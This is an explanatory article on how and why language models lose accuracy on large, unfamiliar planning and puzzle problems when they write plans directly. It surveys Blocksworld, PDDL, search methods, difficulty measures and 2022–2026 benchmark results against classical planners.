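# Why language models struggle most on hard, unfamiliar planning and puzzle problems when they solve them directly

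## What does it mean to solve a planning problem directly, and what makes one hard?

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a computer can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Typical problems include routing delivery trucks, running a lift and pushing boxes around a warehouse. For decades the usual tools were search programs, which try out actions systematically. More recently, researchers have asked language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, to write out plans for the same problems themselves. The models have tended to be less accurate on large and unfamiliar problems. Studies use the word "hard" in several ways, and the meaning of this drop in accuracy depends partly on which one is used.

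### A three-block example

A planning problem consists of a start state, a goal, and a set of actions with rules. A valid plan is any sequence of actions that obeys the rules and ends in a state where the goal holds. Planning researchers have used Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, more than any other example since the 1960s because it is clear and simple, though Slaney and Thiébaux acknowledge in *Blocks World* that it has little practical significance.

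The hand holds one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put a held block on the table, stack a held block on another block, or unstack a block from the one beneath it. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, which are facts the action makes true or false. Picking up and unstacking require an empty hand and a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it. Stacking requires the block underneath to be clear.

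Suppose that A and B stand on the table and C sits on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, discuss this problem under its usual name, Sussman's anomaly. The trouble is that nobody can finish one half of the goal and then the other. Putting A on B first traps B, which still has to go onto C. Putting B on C first buries A under both of them. A plan that works has to interleave the two halves:

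1. Unstack C from A. C is clear and the hand is empty, so this is legal, and A becomes clear.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C. Half of the goal now holds.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. Gupta and Nau count lifting and placing a block as one move, so by their count the plan has length three. Studies count differently, so their plan lengths are hard to compare without checking which method each one uses.

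A validator is a program that executes a proposed plan step by step and checks whether every action is legal and the final state satisfies the goal. It would reject a plan that began by picking up A, because C is in the way. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, however roundabout. Optimal planning requires a plan with the lowest total cost, which is the shortest plan when all actions cost the same. Researchers usually score a satisficing planner by its coverage, the number of test problems it solves.

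### The same problem in formal notation

The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the kinds of object, the facts that can hold of them and the available actions. A separate task file lists the particular objects, the start state and the goal, so one Blocksworld domain file serves for any number of tasks. Here is the unstack action:

```
(:action unstack
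  :parameters (?top ?below - block)
  :precondition (and (on ?top ?below)
                     (clear ?top)
                     (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?top)
               (clear ?below)
               (not (on ?top ?below))
               (not (clear ?top))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

Apart from the names, this matches the definition in *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a benchmark on reasoning about actions. The words with question marks are variables, which step 1 of the plan replaces with C and A.

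In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a state is the set of all facts true at a given moment, and an action applies if that set contains all its preconditions. Applying the action deletes the facts it makes false, adds those it makes true, and leaves the rest unchanged. Step 1 deletes "C is on A", "C is clear" and "the hand is empty", and adds "the hand holds C" and "A is clear". The facts that A and B are on the table remain.

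### Direct inference and classical planners

In direct inference, a language model receives a problem in English or PDDL and writes the whole plan itself, without help from an outside program, search or checker. It can write the plan immediately, or first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text where it may describe states, try a move and abandon it. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compares the two approaches by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and by pairing the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the standard model DeepSeek-V3.

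The experiment in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, is a clear example of direct inference. Each model gets the two PDDL files, a worked example from each of two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It has one attempt and cannot use tools. A validator called VAL then checks the plan, but the result is never returned to the model.

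Asking for a program is a different task. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) had models write a short function that prints the moves of a puzzle. The model has to state a method, and a computer runs the function to produce the moves.

A classical planner, such as the well-known LAMA or Scorpion, reads the same PDDL files but finds plans by search, without a language model. Corrêa and colleagues point to two guarantees that such planners have and direct inference lacks. Soundness means that every plan the planner returns is valid, and completeness means that it finds a plan whenever one exists. Completeness only helps if the planner has enough time and memory, though, and in their comparison each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task.

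### How a search finds the plan

A search starts from the initial state, applies every legal action, stores the resulting states, and picks one of them to continue from. A heuristic is a function that guides this choice by estimating how far a state is from the goal. A crude one counts the goal facts that do not yet hold. Greedy best-first search always continues from the stored state with the lowest estimate.

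The table shows it running on the three-block problem, counting a lift and a placement as one move. "C/A, B" means C sits on A and B stands alone, and the number after each new state is how many goal facts are unmet. When estimates tie, the older state goes first.

| Step | State expanded | New states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C/A, B (2) | A, B, C (2); B/C/A (1); C/B, A (2) |
| 2 | B/C/A (1) | none |
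| 3 | A, B, C (2) | A/B, C (1); A/C, B (2); B/A, C (2); B/C, A (1) |
| 4 | A/B, C (1) | C/A/B (1) |
| 5 | B/C, A (1) | A/B/C (0), the goal |

At step 2 the heuristic sends the search the wrong way. Putting B on C satisfies half the goal, so the estimate drops, but C is still on A. The only legal move from there is to take B off again, which returns to the start. Because the search has a record of the start state, it discards the repeat and goes back to a state it had passed over. Without that record, it could move B on and off C forever. The search reaches the goal after storing ten states and happens to find the shortest plan.

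Greedy search takes no account of the moves already spent, so on larger problems its plans can be needlessly long. A* search, the standard method for optimal planning, adds the cost so far to the estimate and continues from the state with the lowest total. If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, a property called admissibility, A* returns an optimal plan whenever a plan exists. Counting unmet goal facts is not admissible in general, as Weld and Fox note in lecture slides from the University of Washington, because a single action may satisfy several goal facts at once. (In the three-block problem no move satisfies more than one, so there the count is safe.)

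### Four measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of a planning problem's difficulty is the number of objects in it. The Blocksworld problems in *PlanBench*, a widely used benchmark (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), have at most five blocks, while those of Corrêa and colleagues have up to 477.

Another measure is the length of the shortest plan, which grows with the number of objects at a rate that depends on the puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one, *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, where two rows of *n* checkers swap places along a line, Shojaee and colleagues give the minimum as (n + 1)² − 1. Any Blocksworld problem with *n* blocks has a plan of at most 2n moves, because the player can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the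 bottom up.

The size of the search space is a third measure. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements: six single towers, six ways to have a tower of two beside a lone block, and one with all three on the table. Helmert (2025), in *B3. State-Space Search*, tabulates the growth:

| Blocks | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 501 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 |
| 18 | 588,633,468,315,403,843 |

The figures come from counting the ways to stack *n* blocks into *k* towers. We can line up the blocks in n! orders and cut each line into *k* towers at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps. The order of the towers on the table does not matter, so we divide by k!, then sum over *k*.

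These counts leave out states in which the hand holds a block. With those included, Kvarnström (2019), in *The Forward State Space*, counts 22 reachable states for three blocks and 866 for five. He also shows that the PDDL version of the three-block problem has 19 possible facts, and so 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations of true and false. Nearly all of these are impossible, such as a block resting on itself, and a search that starts from a sensible state never reaches them. The number of available actions grows only polynomially with the number of objects, but the number of action sequences, or candidate plans, grows exponentially with their length (*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, 2026).

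A problem can need a long plan but have few possible states, or the reverse. Ten Hanoi disks need 1,023 moves, but each disk can only be on one of three pegs, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, legal states. Ten blocks have about a thousand times as many arrangements but never need more than 20 moves. Lawsen uses the same contrast to argue that plan length is a poor guide to difficulty, since a simple rule determines every Hanoi move. His table gives Hanoi a branching factor of 1, but that applies only to someone who already knows the rule, since a player usually has two or three legal moves.

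Problems with more objects can also be easier to solve by search. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) runs breadth-first search on 200 problems in each of three invented domains. This method tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on. It solved 63.5% of the problems in Rescue Mission, where the median problem has 18 objects, but only 7.5% in Library Books, where the median is 10. The median shortest plan was similar in both, at nine steps in Rescue Mission and eight in Library Books, but those medians cover only the solved problems, and the unsolved ones may well need longer plans.

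Worst-case computational complexity, the fourth measure, describes how the effort of the best possible method grows with problem size on the hardest problems of a family. It does not measure the difficulty of any single instance. Finding some Blocksworld plan is easy, because the method of clearing everything onto the table takes time proportional to the number of blocks. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, as Gupta and Nau proved, so the running time of every known algorithm explodes on the worst cases. They trace the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose W sits above X in one tower and Y above Z in another, and the goal is to have W above Z and Y above X. Neither W nor Y can go to its final place until the other has moved, so one of them has to wait on the table. A single deadlock is trivial to resolve, but when many overlap, it is hard to choose the fewest blocks to set aside.

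Planning in general is harder still. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, but solving them may take an enormous amount of time. Sokoban, the puzzle of pushing boxes onto marked squares, is also PSPACE-complete, according to the University of Alberta's *Automated Planning* course notes. Individual levels can still be easy, such as one with a single box in an open room.

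Difficulty also depends on how much of the state one has to inspect to tell whether a move is legal, a property that Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) examine in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*. In Blocksworld, one only has to check the tops of two towers. In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present, so every crossing requires checking everyone.

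### Three ways to be unfamiliar

A problem is out of distribution when it differs from the problems in a model's training data. The most common test uses larger problems. For example, Mannem and colleagues train small models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and test them on sizes 8 to 10. These tests are easy to set up, but their results are hard to interpret because a larger problem usually also has a longer shortest plan and a larger search space.

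Problems of the same size can also differ in structure. For example, thirty blocks can be stacked in one tall tower or in ten short ones. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) separates these cases by varying the height of the towers, the number of towers and the number of blocks named in the goal.

Finally, the wording can change while the problem stays the same. PlanBench includes an obfuscated version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which "unstack" becomes "feast" and a block that is on another block "craves" it. Step 1 of the plan above becomes "feast object C from object A". Another version uses random strings. A classical planner handles all the versions identically because its search doesn't depend on the names. None of the four measures above can therefore explain a change in a model's accuracy between wordings.

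The training data of commercial models is not public, so calling a problem unfamiliar involves some guesswork. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* acknowledges that Blocksworld under its usual names is probably common in the text that models learn from. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks for their tests, so the models had probably not seen those exact problems, but the domains had been in circulation for years.

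## How far does accuracy fall on the hardest problems, and has this changed by 2026?

Most of the early evidence that language models plan badly comes from one group at Arizona State University, which published PlanBench in 2022 and kept testing new models on it. In the first round, GPT-4 and InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, failed most of the Blocksworld tests. They did best on tests that only restate a goal in another form. Valmeekam and colleagues judged the models of the time "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

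### PlanBench from GPT-4 to o1

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested ten models on the group's standard set of 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and shortest plans of 2 to 16 steps. The models wrote their plans directly, without seeing a worked example. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B did best, solving 62.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 54.8%, GPT-4o 35.5% and GPT-4o mini 8.8%. With a worked example, LLaMA 3.1 405B dropped to 47.3%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about three points.

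On the same 600 problems in Mystery Blocksworld wording, GPT-4 did best with 26 solved (4.3%), and most models solved none unless the prompt included an example. When the prompt also included a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms, GPT-4 reached 10%, against 34.6% on the ordinary wording. Language models are good at converting between notations, so a model that could convert the problem and then plan should have nearly closed this gap.

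OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, and the group tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. The Mystery wording had been public for two years and might have leaked into the training data, so the group also wrote a new version with random strings. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems, while earlier models had solved none.

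The gain shrank quickly on larger problems. When the group tested o1-preview on 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which needed 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, and most of those needed fewer than 28 steps. Some of that drop may come from a limit on computing rather than ability. The amount of reasoning o1-preview produced levelled off as problems got longer, and the group suspected that OpenAI had capped it.

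The group also changed 100 of the small problems so that no plan could reach the goal. Of these, o1-preview correctly reported 27 as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan with no explanation for the other 19. With random strings, it identified only 16 of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

Running a hundred problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in all three wordings on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

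### Two small puzzles that defeated later models

By late 2025 the five-block problems no longer separated the best models, and researchers turned to other puzzles. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) used the 8-puzzle. The solver slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid with one empty square until they are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable arrangements, few enough for an ordinary computer to list, and the hardest need 31 moves. Schepanowski and Ling drew 50 random puzzles, ten from each of five bands of difficulty, and gave them to GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

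The study tested three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second added three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the third showed the same examples solved by a simple search. The search was guided by the Manhattan distance, a heuristic that adds up how many squares each tile is from its place. Each time, the model wrote its whole list of moves at once, so this part of the study is direct inference. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8%, 22% and 30% of the puzzles with the three prompts, respectively. GPT-5-mini never solved more than 8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a single puzzle with one of the prompts, and Llama solved none.

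Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama failed mostly because they made invalid moves, such as sliding a tile that was not next to the empty square, which means the board in the model's reasoning no longer matched the real one. The other common failure was returning to an earlier arrangement. A run ends as soon as a board repeats, even if the remaining moves would have solved the puzzle.

Success did not fall steadily as solutions got longer. All the models did badly on the longest puzzles, but GPT-5-mini, given the step-by-step examples, solved none of the puzzles in the two easiest bands and only one in the middle band. Each band had ten puzzles, so a single puzzle changes the success rate by ten percentage points, and the results are weak evidence of exactly where accuracy drops.

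Schepanowski and Ling next gave the models up to three more attempts, each starting from the last legal board. GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of the puzzles with the search prompt when the feedback also included the error and the length of the shortest solution. Its solved puzzles took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads and writes) and 49 moves, where 21 moves would have been enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from one solved puzzle to nine just by restarting, without any feedback.

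One test removed the need to work out which moves are legal. A program gave the model the current board, the previous move and a list of legal moves, then applied the move the model picked, repeating this for up to 50 moves. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking looped every time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% of the time. GPT-5-mini mostly avoided loops, but it got only about six squares closer to the goal after an average of nearly 47 legal moves.

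Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to keep track of the board. However, each call showed the model only the board and one previous move, so it could avoid undoing its last step but had no record of earlier arrangements. The greedy search in the three-block example would also have gone in circles without its list of visited states. A test that also kept the model's earlier reasoning would show how much of the looping comes from this missing memory.

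*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed nearly all the choices. Its Sokoban levels are straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. Every move goes in the same direction, so a model only has to work out how many moves to write. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, with each length shown in four orientations, and a model passes only if its answer exactly matches the one correct sequence.

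DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B all handled short corridors fairly well. Past 25 to 30 moves their accuracy fell quickly, and on the longest corridors they failed almost completely. Shojaee and colleagues had seen the same three stages on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. On long corridors the models often repeated the same move or piece of reasoning until they hit the 32,768-token limit.

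Monti and colleagues attribute the errors to losing count. If a model has a probability *p* of losing count at each square, it will get a corridor of length *ℓ* right with probability of about (1 − *p*)^*ℓ*. With a 2% error rate, that gives 60% at 25 squares and 13% at 100. The formula fits the general shape of the results, but GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at around 50 squares. They suspect memorisation but have no way to check.

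Monti and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner, so that the model only had to describe the corridor in PDDL. Accuracy improved slightly. The planner almost always returned a valid plan, but often for a corridor of the wrong length, because the model had miscounted the squares. Vertical corridors, which spread over many lines of text, were harder than horizontal ones. The experiment is therefore more evidence of a weakness in reading text maps than in planning. They treat the corridors mainly as a sanity check.

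### Frontier models against planners

The newest model in those two studies is from the GPT-5 generation of August 2025. Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on much larger problems. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. The tasks range from very small ones to a lift problem with 470 passengers and Sokoban levels with 78 boxes. In three domains, the longest plans from the planner LAMA had more than 1,000 steps.

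This is the strict form of direct inference described earlier, which allows one attempt and no tools. The baselines were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved, first with the usual names and then with random strings in their place.

| System | Standard tasks | Obfuscated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
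| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The biggest jump is between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, whose versions are dated less than four months apart. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is that GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.1, was trained for reasoning. Models also wrote much longer correct plans than before. Several had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 for the lift domain had 1,729, so the 25-move limit in the corridor study seems specific to its text maps.

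Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, and each model had only one try per task. Scores vary by a few tasks for no obvious reason. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with the usual names and 39 with random strings. If we count only the best result in each domain, the three planners together solve 253 tasks and the seven models solve 247. The fairest conclusion is a draw, which is still a remarkable change from GPT-3.5's score of zero.

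All of these results concern satisficing planning. On optimal planning, Corrêa and colleagues write, classical planners still have a decisive advantage.

### Strong on Spanner, weak on Rovers

The totals hide large differences between domains. In this table each model has two figures, for standard and then obfuscated tasks, out of 45.

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
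| Spanner | Collect spanners, then tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Floortile | Robots paint a floor in a pattern | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
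| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Rovers | Planetary rovers collect samples and send data | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes entirely from Spanner and Childsnack, where it solved 15 and 21 more tasks. Across the other six domains combined, it solved 25 fewer. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Childsnack, a plan uses the same few steps for each child. Once a model has the pattern, it can repeat it many times, while a search has to handle a great many nearly identical states, because it makes no real difference which sandwich goes to which child.

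The planners had their widest lead in Rovers, where each rover has to move between points, take samples and pictures, and transmit its data, and a good plan divides this work among several rovers. LAMA solved 34 of these tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. In Sokoban, a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 levels, and even Scorpion Maidu solved fewer than half. The comparison with earlier models is still encouraging. Monti and colleagues cite a test in which o1-preview solved only 10 to 12% of Sokoban problems, though that test used a different set.

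Miconic doesn't fit the explanation about repetition. Its plans are extremely repetitive, and all three planners solved every task, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine and GPT-5 missed ten. One possible reason is that Miconic also has some of the longest plans in the set.

Obfuscation hurt the older models most. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its solved tasks, GPT-5 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost under 6%. Google's models show their reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had identified the obfuscated domains. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example when the rules described boxes moving on a grid, but never recognised the other four.

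The model's total fell by seven tasks in both groups, from 141 to 134 across the domains it didn't recognise and from 104 to 97 across those it did. If familiarity explained the high scores, the model should have lost far more tasks in the unrecognised domains. It may still have used general experience with similar planning problems, but recognising a particular domain cannot account for most of its success.

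### What the plans cost to produce

The classical planners in this comparison each ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics-processor memory to run, over a hundred times the planners' memory allowance. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even on tasks both can solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning when tasks were obfuscated with unfamiliar wording, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

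A classical planner is usually the sensible choice for a problem already written in PDDL. Language models have an advantage when nobody has written the problem formally, because they can start from an ordinary description.

### When the model can see the result of each move

The most recent evidence comes from interactive games, in which the model makes a move, sees the result and then chooses the next one. This is easier than direct inference in one respect, because the model doesn't have to track the state by itself and can correct its mistakes. But the games may also require the model to discover the rules.

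ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another in September 2026.

The difference comes from the harness, the program that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with reasoning effort set to none. At maximum effort in the standard harness, it scored 34 points lower. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter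 and $26,000 with the standard harness.

OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between moves. In the 8-puzzle test, GPT-5-Thinking chose one move per call and looped every time. The ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that some of that failure came from starting afresh at every move, though the model and the game were both different.

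With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize noticed that the model wrote compact notes in a kind of invented algebra, recording where objects were and which moves should come next. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote its own maze solvers and search programs. This goes well beyond direct inference because the programs did part of the planning.

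Newer models have since scored at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table running to 20 November 2026, gives GPT-6.2 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, compared with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July. The highest and lowest of these scores are not comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same point about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was scored in the standard harness, and GPT-6 Astra, which was scored with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also depended on the adapter. A fairer measure of progress is Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

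### Where the failures are in 2026

Models now start to fail at much harder problems than they did in 2022, but their failures are still concentrated among the hardest ones. This is clearest in tests that sort problems by difficulty.

Baba Is You is a puzzle game whose rules are spelled out in word blocks on the board. As long as BABA, IS and YOU are in a row, the player controls a creature called Baba. Pushing FLAG, IS and WIN into a row lets the player win the level by reaching the flag. Players can also break a rule by pushing one of its words away. The software company Quesma has models play the game over many turns through coding agents such as Claude Code. Quesma checked whether the models had memorized the solutions and found no sign that they had.

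In July 2026, Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the two models had solved 13 of 14 levels in the Lake, the second stage of the puzzle game Baba Is You. Migdał's *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives level-by-level results from August runs of 14 models on 15 levels, with one attempt per level. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 14 levels, three others solved 13, and the weakest models solved 6.

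The failures are concentrated on a few levels. All 14 models solved Brick Wall and Changeless, while six failed Crab Storage and six failed Submerged Ruins. No model solved Sunken Temple. Gemini 3.7 Flash spent four hours and 536 million tokens on it, at a cost of about $30, but spent under 20 minutes on most other levels.

These results, too, depend on the setup. In an independent test in May, *Baba is Agent* by meffmadd gave models 20 minutes to solve a level where grass surrounds the words FLAG and WIN. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it, and GPT-5.5 gave up. In Migdał's table, GPT-5.5 solved all eight introductory levels on every attempt, and those levels seem to include the same one. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from something else, such as the harness, the time allowed or luck.

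Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, measured difficulty more systematically. The model starts on one Wikipedia page and has to reach another within 30 steps, choosing one link per step. At each step it is given the titles of the pages it can go to and a list of those it has already visited. The test has three levels, based on the number of links in the shortest route.

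| Model | Easy (3–4 links) | Medium (5–6 links) | Hard (7–8 links) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96% | 69.8% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 56.7% | 16% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7% |

The models perform about equally on the easy games but differ widely on the hard ones, where even the best loses about seven in ten. The newer GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 at every level and won only 10% of the hard games. Ziomek and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that the models usually begin sensibly, by heading for a broad topic with many links. If that goes wrong, they often circle between the same pages instead of trying another route. Missing memory can't fully explain this, because the prompt listed the pages they had visited.

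Long routes also require more knowledge of how Wikipedia's topics connect, so the game does not measure planning alone. The group tested that knowledge separately by asking models whether one page links to another. Among models without reasoning training, scores on this test predicted success in the game fairly well. Reasoning models with similar knowledge did up to 20 percentage points better in the game, which the group attributes to better planning.

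Nobody appears to have published a test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on PDDL planning problems by early December 2026, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 out of 360 is the best direct-inference score on a large set of such problems. That score probably understates what the newest models can do, because in Migdał's Baba Is You runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 8 of the 15 Lake levels, while Google's later and smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 14. It is also unknown whether any of the three newest models can solve Sunken Temple.

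## Do models fail because the answers are long?

A long plan gives a model many chances to go wrong, and a single illegal move invalidates the whole plan. If a model gets each step wrong independently with probability *e*, it completes a plan of *L* steps with probability (1 − *e*)^*L*, a formula that Monti and colleagues applied to their Sokoban corridors. Tower of Hanoi is a harder test because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

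| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

A model with an error rate of *e* per step has an even chance of finishing a plan of about 0.69/*e* steps, which is roughly 690 moves at 99.9% accuracy. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the model finish plans ten times as long with the same chance of success. The table also shows that one constant error rate can produce a steep fall in success between 5 and 10 disks, so the fall doesn't prove that anything in the model broke down.

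Small error rates compound over tokens as well as moves. Lawsen calculates that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would write a flawless answer of 10,000 tokens less than 37% of the time. He does not accept that this makes failure inevitable, because the formula does not account for a model that recognises its limits and adapts to them.

### When the error rate changes along the way

The formula treats every step alike, but real models do not behave that way. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight repetitive tasks such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. They found that the formula fits the measured accuracy poorly.

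Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each step of these tasks depends on only a few earlier tokens, but some attention leaks onto irrelevant ones. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the leaks add up, that the largest resulting error grows in proportion to the length *L*, and that the model writes a wrong token once the error passes a threshold. This gives an accuracy of

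γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rL*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The number *r* measures the noise per token, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.

For *q* = 2 the formula shrinks to 1 − exp(−1/(*rL*²)), which is easy to compare with the independent-error formula. If we set both to give 63% accuracy at length 100, they differ elsewhere:

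| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays near perfect for longer and then falls faster. On a graph the drop looks like a cliff, although the model works the same way before and after it.

One of Raju and Netrapalli's tests asked for the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They scrambled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and supplied a rule that determines which disk to move. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves, and their curve matched the fall. The curve did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all, and they suspect the model switches methods as the numbers get longer. When the prompt forced a single method, the curve fitted again. These fits do not establish the mechanism,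 because the curve has two adjustable numbers and a version in which noise grows more slowly fits about as well.

A model could also repair its mistakes. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) tested whether looped transformers, small experimental networks that run the same few layers repeatedly, do this. The networks learned to follow chains of up to 11 relations between entities, and then had to follow longer chains. If *h*ₖ is the chance of a first mistake at step *k*, given that all earlier steps were right, the chance of completing *k* steps without a mistake is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₖ). This holds whether or not errors are independent. If *h* is constant, the product is (1 − *h*)ᵏ, and if *h* rises from step to step, the chance of success falls faster than that.

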